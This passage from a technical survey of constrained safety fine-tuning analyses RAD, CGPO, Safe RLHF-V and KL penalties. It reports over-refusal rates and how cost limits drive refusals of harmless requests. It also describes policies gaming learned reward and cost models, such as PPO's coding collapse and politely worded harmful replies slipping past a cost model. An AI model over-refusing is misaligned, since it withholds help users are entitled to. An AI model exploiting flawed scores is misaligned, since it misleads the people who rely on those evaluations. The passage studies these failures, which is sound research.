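$$r(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\lambda\sum_i g_i\,\mathbf 1\big[c(x,y)\le q_i\big].$$

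4. A policy-gradient update makes high-scoring responses more likely, and λ rises if the total improvement is below κ.

The last term of the score is a safety bonus. A response with a low cost falls below more of the quantiles, so it receives more of the weights g_i. The update uses REINFORCE, which needs no second network to predict future reward. RAD samples two responses per prompt and compares their scores. As a result, the RAD runs needed two GPUs, while the Safe RLHF runs needed four.

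### Weights and spectral risk measures

The developer can make some quantiles count more than others by putting a weight w(q) inside the integral for G. This connects RAD to spectral risk measures, which Acerbi introduced in 2002 and which are common in finance and insurance. A spectral risk measure is a weighted average of the cost quantiles,

$$\rho_w(\pi)=\int_0^1 w(q)\,Q_{\pi}(q)\,dq,$$

with weights that add up to one and never fall as q rises. Equal weights give the mean, and putting all the weight evenly on the worst tenth gives the CVaR of that tenth. Between these two, the weights can rise gradually. The RAD team tried linear weights, 2q, and power weights, 3q², as well as exponential weights and a form based on Wang's work on insurance pricing. They also tried concentrating the weight around the 90% quantile, known in finance as value at risk (VaR). This is not a spectral risk measure,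 because the weight falls again above that quantile.

Write G_w for the weighted total of improvements and H_w for the weighted total of reverse violations, the amounts by which quantiles got worse. Subtracting one from the other gives the change in spectral risk:

$$G_w(\pi)-H_w(\pi)=\rho_w(\pi_{\text{ref}})-\rho_w(\pi).$$

If no quantile got worse, H_w is zero, and an improvement of at least κ lowers the spectral risk by at least κ. The paper calls this universal control because the same argument works for any choice of weights. Strict dominance is universal in a stronger sense, because it raises no quantile and so no spectral risk measure can rise. One RAD run gives a guarantee only for the weighting used in training, and only when reverse violations vanish.

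### What the relaxed constraint permits

A policy can meet the requirement G(π) ≥ κ even if it is worse than the reference policy at some quantiles, because G(π) counts only improvements. Suppose every response of the reference policy has a cost of 0. A policy whose responses have a cost of −20 in 60% of cases and +15 in 40% has a total improvement of 0.6 · 20 = 12. It meets the requirement for κ = 10, although 40% of its responses are harmful and the reference policy has no harmful responses.

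An expected-cost limit would reject this policy, because its mean cost is −6 and the corresponding limit for κ = 10 is −10. With equal weights, RAD's constraint is never stricter than the matching limit on the mean. A policy whose mean cost is κ below the reference's has G − H = κ, so G must be at least κ. The two constraints are identical if no quantile got worse, and otherwise RAD's is weaker. The same holds for any other weighting when RAD's constraint is compared with a direct limit on the corresponding spectral risk.

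In the four-reply example, with equal weights, β = 1 and κ = 0.4, RAD's ideal policy gives harmful replies about 12% of the time, compared with 7% under a mean limit set 0.4 below the reference. RAD's policy refuses only 16% of the time and gives safe help 72% of the time. Most people would welcome the reverse violation here, in which safe help replaces refusals, but the constraint treats it the same way as a rise in the worst costs.

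Two further consequences follow from RAD's formulas. They are derivations, not results that the paper reports.

**The acceptable policies do not form a convex set.** Suppose the reference policy's costs are −20 half the time and +20 half the time. A policy that always costs 0 improves the upper half by 20 points, so G = 10. A policy that costs −20 in 75% of cases and +60 in 25% also has G = 10, because the cost falls from +20 to −20 at a quarter of the quantiles. If a coin toss decides which of these two policies responds to each prompt, G is only 7.5. With κ = 10, both policies pass but their mixture fails. The guarantee that the right multiplier leads to the constrained optimum therefore no longer applies, and training may settle on a local optimum.

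**Without smoothing, the gradient is zero at any quantile that is worse than the reference.** Such a quantile adds nothing to G, even if it is lowered slightly. In the −20/+15 case, only a response with a cost of −20 or less gets the safety bonus. Training can still favour replacing a +15 response with a −20 one, but the bonus does not favour a cost of +5 over +15. Smoothing restores some gradient, but the team set χ to 0.01, which has almost no effect if quantiles differ by several cost points.

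Reversing the constraint to limit H, the total by which quantiles got worse, would fix both problems. This limit defines a convex set, and the gradient of H acts exactly where the policy is worse than the reference. Setting the limit to zero gives strict dominance. AOT's loss is closer to this approach because it penalizes violations and doesn't require a minimum total of improvements.

The RAD paper acknowledges that its guarantee depends on reverse violations vanishing, but says that in practice they shrink during training and typically approach zero near convergence. This is plausible, because the safety bonus never favours a more harmful response over a less harmful one, and only the reward can push the upper quantiles up. However, the published results give only the difference between improvements and reverse violations, so they don't show how small the reverse violations became. If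 they did vanish, RAD with equal weights enforced the same limit as Safe RLHF.

### Ranks instead of costs

RAD's update also takes a shortcut that may matter more than the form of the constraint. To move a quantile, the trainer needs the density of costs around it. This density is unknown, so the RAD team leaves it out, citing Li, Ruan and Geng's paper on quantile constraints in reinforcement learning.

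If the density were included and the policy were better than the reference at every quantile, equal weights would give the usual penalty λc. Without the density, the bonus for a response depends only on the share of current responses with an equal or higher cost, so training penalizes a response for its rank. If the worst 1% of responses had a cost of +1,000 instead of +10, the bonus would stay the same.

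The table gives the resulting penalties when a policy currently produces the four replies in their usual proportions and is compared with a more harmful reference policy. The penalties are relative to a refusal, in units of λ.

| Reply and cost | Mean limit | RAD, equal weights | RAD, exponential | RAD, CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal, −2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Safe help, −1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.18 | 0 |
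| Harmful help, +3 | 5 | 0.80 | 0.53 | 0 |
| Catastrophic help, +10 | 12 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.90 |

With equal weights, the penalty grows by 0.50 from a refusal to safe help but by only 0.19 from harmful to catastrophic help. Under the mean limit, the same steps are 1 and 7. Exponential weights restore some of the emphasis on catastrophic help, with steps of 0.18 and 0.44. CVaR weights separate the catastrophic reply from the rest but don't discourage ordinary harmful help, because harmful replies already make up more than a tenth of the total. This gives a reason to expect tail weights to help RAD more than they would help a method that used the costs themselves.

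### Results on Qwen2.5-3B

The team fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B on the Alpaca data to get the reference policy. They trained reward and cost models on BeaverTails preferences, then compared RAD with Safe RLHF. Both methods used β = 0.1, and RAD used κ = 10. Since the reference policy's mean cost was close to zero, they gave Safe RLHF a limit of −10.

The table orders the RAD variants by the share of their weight on the worst 10% of responses, calculated from the published formulas. The differences compare each RAD model with Safe RLHF, and positive values favour RAD. One difference weights all quantiles equally, so it tracks mean cost, and the other uses the model's own weights. HarmBench is a public set of adversarial harmful requests, and GPT-4o mini judged which model's response was less harmful. The figures are means over three random seeds, with standard deviations for the first three measures.

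| Weighting | Weight on worst 10% | Safe share | Difference, equal weights | Difference, own weights | HarmBench wins / losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | – | 0.93 ± 0.00 | – | – | – |
| Equal | 10% | 0.92 ± 0.05 | +7.9 ± 11.2 | +7.9 ± 11.2 | 38.0% / 39.8% |
| Wang | 14% | 0.96 ± 0.00 | +5.7 ± 5.0 | +27.9 ± 15.0 | 24.7% / 25.5% |
| Linear | 19% | 0.94 ± 0.03 | −7.3 ± 7.6 | −0.5 ± 11.6 | 34.2% / 28.9% |
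| Power | 27% | 0.96 ± 0.01 | −3.5 ± 6.3 | +9.5 ± 8.7 | 30.4% / 20.7% |
| Exponential | 27% | 0.96 ± 0.01 | +8.2 ± 11.0 | +22.2 ± 10.0 | 28.0% / 19.9% |
| VaR | 41% | 0.88 ± 0.10 | −66.1 ± 46.7 | −3.0 ± 10.9 | 39.6% / 31.8% |
| CVaR | 100% | 0.97 ± 0.00 | −12.5 ± 2.8 | +56.6 ± 10.4 | 28.6% / 24.9% |

All the trained models were much safer than the reference policy, which had a safe share of 0.55. The paper concludes that RAD models consistently produce more safe responses than the baselines, but the variants with equal weights and with VaR weights had lower safe shares than Safe RLHF.

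The differences are not in cost points, because the team did not normalize the weights. The sign of a difference and its size relative to the spread are more informative than its value. The Wang figure is particularly inflated, since the weights from the printed formula add up to about 2.85. With three seeds, a mean has to be about 2.5 times its standard deviation to pass an ordinary test at the 95% level. Only CVaR passes when each method is measured with its own weights. CVaR weighting also did reliably worse than Safe RLHF on the equal-weight difference, so it improved the tail but made the average somewhat worse, as a developer who chose it would expect.

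Equal weighting showed no clear gain on any measure. Its safe share differed from Safe RLHF's by much less than the variation between seeds, and on HarmBench it lost slightly more often than it won. It also lost to the reference policy in 25.1% of HarmBench comparisons, compared with 11.5% for Safe RLHF. If the gains came from constraining the whole distribution instead of the mean, as the team suggests, equal weighting should have benefited too.

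Tail weighting is a better explanation. On HarmBench, RAD trails Safe RLHF by 1.8 points with equal weights but leads by 9.7 with power weights and 8.1 with exponential weights. The lead is only 3.7 points with CVaR, which ignores the 90% of responses outside the tail. The pattern is suggestive, but the spreads are large. Power weighting has the most convincing result, with standard deviations under 3 points for both wins and losses.

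The comparison with Safe RLHF also changes several things at once. RAD used REINFORCE where Safe RLHF used PPO, and RAD included the KL penalty only in the reward. A run with RAD's training algorithm and a direct limit on a spectral risk measure would show whether the dominance constraint adds anything beyond the risk measure's weights.

The evaluation on BeaverTails has a more basic weakness, because the cost model used in training also scored the results. Those results call for caution, since CVaR weighting has by far the largest own-weight difference under this cost model but only a small lead on HarmBench under an outside judge. The paper also gives only the standard pairwise loss for the cost model, so the model's zero point may be as uncertain as in HC-RLHF.

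The reward model used in training likewise judged helpfulness. All RAD variants beat the reference policy. The variants with VaR, CVaR and linear weights lost to Safe RLHF more often than they won, and the others were about even. HarmBench adds no evidence about helpfulness, because GPT-4o mini judged only harmlessness there and a model could do well by refusing everything.

One BeaverTails result favours CVaR. When RAD with equal weights was less helpful than the reference policy, 65% of its responses were safe, compared with 95% when it was more helpful. Safe RLHF had a similar gap, at 61% and 96%. For RAD with CVaR weights, the figures were 92% and 98%, so this model was much less likely to be unhelpful and unsafe at once.

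### Comparing each example with itself

RAD compares two pooled distributions, so an improvement on one prompt can hide a deterioration on another. *Beyond Average Safety*, from September 2026, prevents this by comparing the trained and reference models on each example. It applies to supervised fine-tuning, where a developer adapts a model to a new task and wants to preserve its safe behaviour.

The method starts with prompts and stored safe answers. For each one, it measures how much fine-tuning has lowered the log-probability of the stored answer:

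$$\Delta_i=\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i\mid x_i)-\log\pi(y_i\mid x_i).$$

In the main experiments, Δ may exceed 0.1 on at most 5% of the examples. A Δ of 0.1 means that the answer's probability fell by about 10%, and an increase on one example can't offset a drop on another.

Counting violations gives no useful gradient, so training replaces the count with a ramp, max(1 + 10(Δ − 0.1), 0), which simplifies to max(10Δ, 0). The constraint then limits the average drop in log-probability to 0.005, counting rises as zero. This is much stricter than the 5% rule. If one example in a hundred lost a full nat, the policy would satisfy the rule but fail the training constraint.

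At each step, the method computes the ordinary fine-tuning update and checks whether it would move the model too quickly towards violating the constraint. If so, it makes the smallest correction that prevents this. The size of the correction acts like a Lagrange multiplier, but the method recalculates it at every step instead of accumulating past violations. Sampling noise can still cause violations, so the paper suggests a safety margin to reduce them.

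The experiments used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and two Qwen 3.5 models on sentiment classification, news classification and school mathematics. Half of the 1,000 fine-tuning examples were harmful requests with harmful answers. The paper reports that its method consistently outperformed existing defences in this setting.

The constraint protects the stored answers, which are only a tiny part of what a model can say. A long stored refusal might have a probability of one in a billion. Fine-tuning could preserve that probability while shifting most of the remaining probability from other refusals to harmful answers. RAD scores the responses that the model generates, so it could detect such a shift if the cost model recognized the harm.

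## Over-refusal, cost-model errors and use in larger systems, 2024 to 2026

A refusal satisfies almost any constraint on harm, and many safety tests use only prompts that a model should refuse or handle with care. A model can do well on these tests and still refuse harmless questions, which researchers call over-refusal.

*XSTest* (2023) measures over-refusal with 250 safe prompts, many of which contain alarming words. One version of Llama 2 fully refused 38% of them and partly refused another 21.6%. GPT-4 fully refused 6.4% overall, but it refused 52% of the safe prompts about the privacy of fictional characters. On a different set of 340 safe prompts, *Beyond Over-Refusal* (2025) found refusal rates of 3.9% for DeepSeek-R1 and 5.4% for Llama-3.3. Models that refused few safe prompts also tended to refuse few unsafe ones.

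Over-refusal rates depend on which prompts count as harmless. When OpenAI used XSTest for *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (2024), it dropped 52 of the 250 prompts because they fell outside the scope of its content policy. *OR-Bench* (2024) offers 80,000 prompts and tested 32 models. It calls refusal "a false binary" because a model can often help with part of a request.

These figures describe finished models that combine many kinds of training, so they don't isolate the effect of an outcome constraint. Zhang and colleagues, who developed RSA, report that Safe RLHF models tend to reply evasively or refuse, but give no refusal rates.

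### How a cost limit produces refusals

Some harmless requests sound dangerous, such as asking how to kill the lights. Suppose the reference policy answers this request 90% of the time and refuses 10%. If the answer has a reward of 2 and the refusal a reward of 0, training on reward alone with β = 1 would cut refusals to 1.5%.

With a cost limit added, the refusal costs −2 and the answer should cost −1, like safe help in the four-reply example. A cost model that reacts to the word "kill" might instead give the answer a cost of +3. If such requests are rare, the other prompts determine λ. The table uses the four-reply example for dangerous prompts and assumes that every reply to an ordinary prompt costs −2.

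| Limit and training prompts | λ | Refusals, correct cost | Refusals, mistaken cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit of 0, all dangerous | 0.305 | 2.0% | 6.5% |
| Limit of −1.5, 40% dangerous | 0.545 | 2.5% | 19% |
| Limit of −1.5, all dangerous | 1.52 | 6.4% | 97% |

The cost model's error does little damage under a loose limit, but under a strict limit, with only dangerous prompts in training, it makes the policy refuse almost every time. Raising the share of ordinary prompts in training lowers λ, which reduces these refusals but also loosens the limit on dangerous prompts.

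Even with correct costs, a stricter limit increases refusals. RePO's penalty applies only to costs above zero, so refusals would stay at 1.5% for any λ, but it would still penalize the answer if the cost model scored it +3.

A neural network also generalizes from one prompt to another. If the training data contains many dangerous prompts with the word "kill" and no harmless ones, the network may learn to refuse any prompt that contains it. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) cites recent work that traces many safety failures to this kind of overgeneralization from wording or meaning.

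### Meta's judges

A developer can also treat a false refusal as a violation. At Meta, Xu, Helenowski and colleagues (2024), in *The Perfect Blend*, did this with Constrained Generative Policy Optimization (CGPO). CGPO replaces the cost score with several judges, each of which passes or fails a response:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \Pr_{\pi}(\text{the response passes every judge})=1,\quad \mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})\le K_{\max}.$$

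This again requires every response to be acceptable, a requirement that Dai and colleagues had dropped, and it replaces the KL penalty with a limit. Some judges are simple programs that compare a mathematical answer with the known solution or run code through tests. Others are language models that check for safety violations, factual errors or false refusals.

CGPO has no multiplier to learn. Xu and colleagues tried three ways of handling violations.

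| Version | Response that fails a judge | Limit on distance from the reference policy |
|---|---|---|
| CRPG | Gets a score of zero | Score shrinks as the response's log-ratio grows |
| CRRAFT | Dropped from training | Drops responses whose log-ratio is too large |
| CODPO | Becomes the rejected response in a DPO pair | Relies on the KL term built into DPO |

CRPG first compares each response with a baseline response ȳ to the same prompt. A response that passes every judge gets the score

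$$\sigma\big(r(x,y)-r(x,\bar y)\big)\cdot\max\!\left(1-\frac{1}{K_{\max}}\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)},\;0\right),$$

and any other response gets zero. The first factor lies between 0 and 1 and estimates the probability that the response is better than the baseline. Since no score can be below zero, a violation never beats a passing response, however high its reward. Adjusting a multiplier is therefore unnecessary.

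In the four-reply example, if safe help is the baseline and training starts from the reference policy, the second factor is 1. Safe help then scores 0.50, a refusal 0.12, and both harmful replies zero. CRPG subtracts the average score, here about 0.21, before updating the policy. The update makes safe help more likely and the other three replies less likely. The refusal loses probability even though it passed the safety judge, because its score is below average.

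The second factor gives even a good response a score of zero, the same as a violation, if the response becomes so much more likely than under the reference policy that its log-ratio reaches K_max. With K_max = 3, a response with a reference probability of 1% scores zero when its probability reaches about 20%. A violation scores zero whatever its log-ratio, so this factor, unlike RePO's KL penalty, never rewards a harmful response for being common under the reference policy.

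Xu and colleagues prove that, under some assumptions, the probability of a violation with CRPG shrinks towards zero as training continues. The proof covers the version without the KL factor.

CGPO also separates prompts by task. General chat, instruction following, mathematics and code, user engagement, and harmful requests each get their own judges and settings, and a suitable reward model, so safe answers to ordinary questions can't offset harmful answers to dangerous ones. The KL limit is looser for mathematics and code, where the judges can check answers precisely, than for general chat, where they can't.

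The experiments started from the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.0 base model. After supervised fine-tuning and a short round of DPO, the team trained the CGPO versions and a PPO baseline for 600 steps each. For the DPO baseline, they continued the initial DPO training instead. The violation rates below come from adversarial prompts, and the false-refusal rates come from harmless prompts that sound dangerous. HumanEval is a set of programming problems, which the models were given without worked examples.

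| Model | Safety violations | False refusals | AlpacaEval 2 win rate | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 3% | 18% | 10.9% | 9% |
| DPO | 2% | 17% | 16.3% | 59% |
| PPO | 3% | 12% | 24.8% | 0.6% |
| CRPG | 5% | 4% | 25.9% | 76% |
| CRRAFT | 2% | 12% | 43.2% | 70% |
| CODPO | 1% | 24% | 18.1% | 57% |

All three CGPO versions used the same prompts, reward models and judges, yet their false-refusal rates ranged from 4% to 24%. The fewer false refusals a version had, the more safety violations it had. So adding a judge for false refusals did not remove the trade-off, and the training algorithm largely determined each model's balance between the two. CRRAFT matched PPO's false-refusal rate with slightly fewer violations and had by far the highest AlpacaEval win rate.

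CRPG's 4% on the false-refusal test is impressive, but XSTest partly inspired that test and was also included in the general-chat training prompts. The model may have learned this style of prompt more than the general distinction between harmless and harmful requests. No version met the requirement of zero violations on the adversarial test.

The evidence for the judges is strongest in programming. PPO's HumanEval score fell to 0.6% without worked examples in the prompt, but it still solved 66% of the problems with them. It could probably still program but had learned to answer in a way that scored well with its reward model and failed the tests. When the team removed all the judges from CRPG, its programming scores without worked examples also fell sharply after about 180 steps. The published ablation covers only mathematics and programming, so it doesn't show how much the judges affected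 refusals.

*The Perfect Blend* documents an outcome constraint at a scale close to practical use, but in an experiment built mainly on open data, not in the training of a released assistant. *Boosting LLM Reasoning via Spontaneous Self-Correction* (2025) restates CGPO's optimization problem as background to its work on reasoning. The restated constraint requires only that the probability of passing be greater than zero, which is presumably a misprint, since almost any language model meets that condition.

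### Safe RLHF with images

*Safe RLHF-V* extends Safe RLHF to images. Its dataset, BeaverTails-V, contains about 32,000 prompts, with separate labels for helpfulness and safety. The safety scale runs from −3 to +3 and rates a reply with warnings and guidance (2 or 3) above a bare refusal (0 or 1).

The team found training much less stable than with text alone. Ordinary multiplier updates could make the model collapse, so the team capped λ. In the published training curve, λ quickly rises to the cap and stays there while the model becomes safer. λ then oscillates and finally drops to zero, which suggests that the final model met the limit with some margin.

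Capping λ prevents the runaway growth that Safe RLHF allows when a limit can't be met, but it can also leave an achievable limit unmet. In the four-reply example with β = 1 and a separate KL term, meeting a limit of −1.5 requires λ = 1.52. With λ capped at 1, the mean cost would settle at −1.30, above the limit.

The researchers trained three 7-billion-parameter models and used GPT-4o to compare each one with its original version on five test sets. The averages below weight each test set equally.

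| Original model | Safety win rate | Helpfulness win rate |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 68% | 75% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 71% | 73% |
| LLaVA-1.6-7B | 67% | 67% |

The paper's headline gains of about 34% in both safety and helpfulness appear to be relative to a 50% win rate, and correspond roughly to the 67% win rates for LLaVA-1.6-7B.

Training on safety alone can improve safety much more than constrained training does. On BeaverTails-V, LLaVA-1.5-7B had a safety win rate of 95.7% after PPO on the safety labels, compared with 57.9% after Safe RLHF-V, the constrained method. A developer who wants more safety from Safe RLHF-V has to set a stricter limit.

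The paper also compares the adaptive multiplier with fixed weights on Qwen2-VL-7B. Results with fixed weights depended heavily on the chosen value, and extreme values produced gibberish. The adaptive multiplier brought both win rates to near 70% for every starting value.

The cost model needed more data than the reward model.

| Training pairs | Reward model, ranking | Cost model, ranking | Cost model, safe or unsafe |
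|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 82.2% | 54.5% | 66.1% |
| 10,000 | 83.6% | 76.6% | 87.8% |
| 15,000 | 84.5% | 79.3% | 87.8% |
| 30,000 | 86.3% | 80.4% | 89.7% |

With 5,000 pairs, the cost model ranked responses barely better than chance. Its accuracy rose steeply up to 10,000 pairs and then levelled off, so more labels of the same kind would probably not remove the remaining errors.

Wrongly flagging safe responses can contribute to over-refusal. The team trained a separate filter, Beaver-Guard-V, on the same dataset. It wrongly flagged 47% of the safe examples when the labels only distinguished safe from unsafe, and 20% when they graded harm as minor, moderate or severe. Even at the lower rate, a constraint based on such a classifier would penalize one safe answer in five.

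### Exploiting the cost model

Accuracy on a fixed test set is a poor guide to how well a cost model works during fine-tuning, because fine-tuning makes responses with high rewards and low estimated costs more likely, including some harmful responses whose costs the model underestimates.

Splitting harmful help in the four-reply example into two versions shows the effect. The usual version has a reference probability of 18% and a cost of +3. The other has a reference probability of 1% and is just as harmful, but the cost model scores it −2, the same as a refusal, because it is worded politely. Both have a reward of 3, and β = 1.

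| Share of replies | Reference policy | Reward only | Limit of 0 | Limit of −1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, detected | 19% | 59% | 29% | 0.5% |
| Harmful, misjudged as safe | 1% | 2.8% | 5.9% | 15% |

The stricter limit reduces total harm, but it makes the misjudged reply fifteen times as common as under the reference policy. An evaluation with the same cost model would count only 0.5% of replies as harmful. Limits on quantiles, CVaR or dominance would not help, because they all rely on the same mistaken score.

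The most direct remedy is to collect new labels on the current policy's responses and retrain the score model, as Safe RLHF did in each round. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested how well this works for reward models. They simulated human labels with a 7-billion-parameter gold reward model and trained a 410-million-parameter policy against much smaller proxy reward models. Each of the four rounds added labels for 1,000 instructions.

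The gap between proxy and gold scores shrank from round to round. In the first round, the gold score became negative once the KL divergence passed about 200 nats. By the fourth round, it stayed positive even at high KL divergence when the policy restarted from the supervised model each round. But most methods gained little after the third round, and some overoptimization remained. The distributions of proxy and gold scores also drifted apart again at high KL divergence in every round, which comparing average scores can miss.

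Two choices mattered most. Training the reward model on labels from all rounds worked better than using only the latest labels or a constant-size sample. Restarting the policy from the supervised model was more robust than continuing from the previous policy. Once a continued policy had overoptimized, it rarely recovered, and its mean gold score did not rise above zero in the third and fourth rounds.

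Safe RLHF started each round from its latest model and still improved, perhaps because people checking the model would have caught a collapse before the next round. Wolf and colleagues also used a KL coefficient of only 0.0001, compared with 0.1 in Safe RLHF. The reward scales differ, so the coefficients aren't directly comparable, but such a weak penalty probably made overoptimization more likely.

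The experiment didn't include a cost model. Cost estimates may be less affected, since the pressure to lower them eases once the policy meets the limit. But training for reward still pushes the policy towards harmful replies that the cost model misses, so new labels should focus on responses with a high reward and a low estimated cost.

### Pessimistic estimates

A developer can also train several reward models and distrust responses that the models score differently. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) trained five reward models on the same labels, changing only the random seed. They compared three ways of combining the scores: the mean, the lowest score, and the mean minus a multiple of the variance. They also ran tests with 25% of the labels wrong to imitate disagreement between people.

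With best-of-n sampling, neither pessimistic score led to overoptimization, even with the wrong labels, but the mean did with those labels. With PPO, pessimism alone only reduced overoptimization, but adding a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.01 eliminated it with no notable loss of quality. A single reward model needed a KL penalty 20 times as strong to eliminate overoptimization, and performance suffered significantly.

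This is some of the clearest evidence that a KL penalty works best alongside a better score. The penalty keeps the policy near responses like those the models were trained on, and the ensemble lowers the score where the models' predictions differ. Using both lets the policy improve more than a strong penalty alone would.

Wolf and colleagues got weaker results when they combined reward models from successive rounds. With 70-million-parameter reward models, averaging the scores was little better than using only the latest model. With 160-million-parameter models, averaging and taking the lowest score both helped much more, and by the fourth round the combined models did nearly as well as a single model trained on all the labels.

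For a constraint on harm, the pessimistic choice is to use the highest cost estimated by any model in the ensemble. If one of five cost models recognized the politely worded harmful reply, the policy would receive the full penalty for it. But five models trained on the same labels may all make the same mistake. Using the highest estimate also makes over-refusal worse. If each cost model wrongly flags 5% of harmless answers and their errors are independent, the five together flag 23% of them. When the errors overlap, the ensemble flags fewer harmless answers, but it also catches fewer of the harmful ones that a single model misses.

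## Where the KL penalty and the outcome constraint conflict

In Coste and colleagues' experiments, a KL penalty and a more cautious score worked better together than either did alone. An outcome constraint doesn't always combine as well with the penalty, because it may require the policy to move away from the reference policy. How much the two conflict depends on how often the reference policy is harmful and on the exact constraint.

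### How far a policy must move to remove harm

Write p for the harmful share under the reference policy and q for the harmful share after training. A standard theorem gives the smallest possible divergence between the two policies:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})\;\ge\;q\log\frac{q}{p}+(1-q)\log\frac{1-q}{1-p}.$$

By the chain rule for KL divergence, which Kwa and colleagues use in one of their proofs, the total divergence is the divergence between the trained and original models' shares of harmful responses, plus the average divergence within the harmful and harmless groups. The second term can't be negative, and it is zero if training keeps the proportions inside each group. The minimum divergence for a given harmful share is therefore the first term. For a policy with no harmful responses, this is −log(1−p), where p is the original model's harmful share.

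| Harmful share under the reference policy | Minimum KL to remove all harm | Minimum KL to reach a 1% harmful share |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.22 nats | 0.18 nats |
| 50% | 0.69 | 0.64 |
| 90% | 2.3 | 2.2 |
| 99% | 4.6 | 4.5 |
| 99.99% | 9.2 | 9.1 |

The KL penalty is only a small obstacle to removing harmful outputs when the reference policy produces them half the time or less. At β = 0.1, removing a 50% harmful share incurs a penalty of about 0.07 points of reward.

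In Safe RLHF, Dai and colleagues reduced the share of harmful responses on their evaluation set from 53.08% to 2.45%, which requires a divergence from Alpaca-7B of at least 0.64 nats. This calculation assumes that the models sampled their responses. When Dai and colleagues scored the same models automatically, they used greedy search, which always picks the most likely next token. If the human judges also saw greedy responses, a small change in probabilities could have changed many of them from harmful to harmless, and the true minimum would be lower.

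The average rate of harm can also understate how far the policy must move from the reference. Suppose the reference policy is harmful 99% of the time on half of the prompts and 7% of the time on the other half. The average is 53%, but removing all the harm requires an average KL divergence of at least 2.3 nats per prompt, compared with 0.76 if the rate were 53% on every prompt. Nearly all of the 2.3 nats comes from the prompts on which the reference policy is almost always harmful.

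On those prompts the two terms conflict. If 99% of the reference policy's responses to a prompt are harmful, no policy within a hard limit of 1 nat of KL divergence can lower that share below about 64%. The same limit is enough to eliminate harmful responses when they start at 50%. If the reference policy never gives a harmless response to a prompt, no policy with finite divergence can lower the share at all.

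A single penalty on harm across all prompts barely changes the model's behavior in these hard cases, because it multiplies the odds of a harmful response by the same factor on every prompt. A penalty just strong enough to cut the harmful share of responses from 50% to 1% on one prompt would cut it from 99.99% to only about 99% on another. The model can therefore meet a limit on the overall harmful share while still complying with almost every harmful request of one particular kind.

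Successful attacks are likely to produce prompts that the reference policy often answers harmfully. In the second and third rounds of Safe RLHF, the team added prompts that had just drawn harmful answers from the current model, then used that model as the reference policy for the next round. The KL penalty therefore pulled the new policy towards answers the team was trying to remove. At β = 0.1 the pull was probably weak, since the penalty for eliminating harmful answers is only 0.46 points of reward even if they made up 99% of the reference policy's answers. The pull would be stronger with a larger β or a reference policy that almost never refuses.

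### Rare harm costs little distance

The same theorem explains why a KL penalty gives little protection against rare harm. Raising the harmful share a hundredfold, from 0.1% to 10%, can require as little as 0.37 nats of KL divergence. Removing a 31% harmful share can require the same amount, so the penalty can be the same for a large increase in a rare harm as for a large improvement in safety.

At β = 0.1, a reward advantage of only about 0.47 points is enough for harmful responses to make up 10% of the optimal policy's output. Reward models often give two responses to the same prompt scores that differ by much more than this.

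Kwa and colleagues approximate the KL divergence from making a single response more likely as q log(q/p), where p is the response's probability under the reference policy and q is its probability after training. The approximation is accurate when q is small but much larger than p. If the trained policy gives a response 1% of the time, the divergence is a little under 0.1 nats when the response was one in a million under the reference policy, and just over 0.2 nats when it was one in a trillion. At that 1% rate, making the response ten times rarer under the reference policy adds only about 0.02 nats.

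An outcome constraint can detect this change when a KL penalty can't. A 1% limit on the harmful share would rule out the 10% policy regardless of its divergence. This is the clearest reason to use both terms, but the constraint works only if the cost model detects the harm.

### Heavy-tailed errors

A small divergence is most dangerous when a few responses have enormous, mistaken rewards. The heavy-tail theorem in *Catastrophic Goodhart* covers this case. Let q and p be the probabilities that the policy and the reference model give to responses with a reward above t. The tail matters because the divergence depends on q log(q/p). Suppose q = 1/t, which adds about a point or more to the policy's mean reward. As t grows, q shrinks, while log(1/p) grows at a rate that depends on the tail. The table compares a heavy tail, where p = 1/t³, with a light one, where p = e⁻ᵗ.

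| Reward level t | Probability after training | KL, heavy tail | KL, light tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 0.37 nats | 0.67 nats |
| 100 | 1% | 0.08 | 0.94 |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.01 | 0.99 |

When reward errors are heavy-tailed, the policy can get the same extra reward with less KL divergence by exploiting rarer and more extreme errors. This doesn't work when the errors are light-tailed, and Kwa and colleagues prove that in that case a bounded divergence allows only a bounded gain, which shrinks to zero as the divergence does.

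The theorem shows that such policies exist, but training may not find them. Kwa and colleagues think that with an ordinary KL penalty, reward and divergence are more likely to grow together. They are more worried about a cap on the divergence, or a β that adjusts to keep it near a target. They imagine a policy that can change how good its ordinary responses are, how often it exploits an error and how extreme the exploits are. More extreme exploits increase the divergence, so the policy has to reduce it elsewhere. Once mean reward is high, lowering the quality of ordinary responses loses less reward than exploiting errors less often.

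Light tails alone aren't enough for safety. Kwa and colleagues describe errors that average zero at every level of true quality but vary widely for mediocre responses and vanish for very good or very bad ones. Selecting for ever higher scores then favors mediocre responses whose errors happen to raise their scores. This may help explain why Gao and colleagues saw quality fall even though the reward models that Kwa and colleagues tested looked mostly light-tailed.

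An expected-cost constraint has the weakness the theorem describes, because it also relies on the mean of a learned score. If the cost model mistakenly gives a few responses extremely low costs, a policy can produce them occasionally to bring its mean cost under any limit. Its other responses can stay as harmful as before while its KL divergence stays close to zero, so neither the constraint nor the KL penalty would prevent the harm.

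RePO closes this loophole by counting every cost below zero as zero. A limit on the share of harmful responses also closes it, because an extremely low cost on one response can't offset a cost above the threshold on another. Capping the reward limits how far it can be exploited. Kwa and colleagues warn that a cap can distort the goal when extreme outcomes matter, as in stock trading, where a trader with capped rewards would have no reason to care about huge gains or losses.

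### Chi-squared penalties

Another option is to replace KL with a measure that reacts more strongly to rare responses. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, make the case for the chi-squared divergence:

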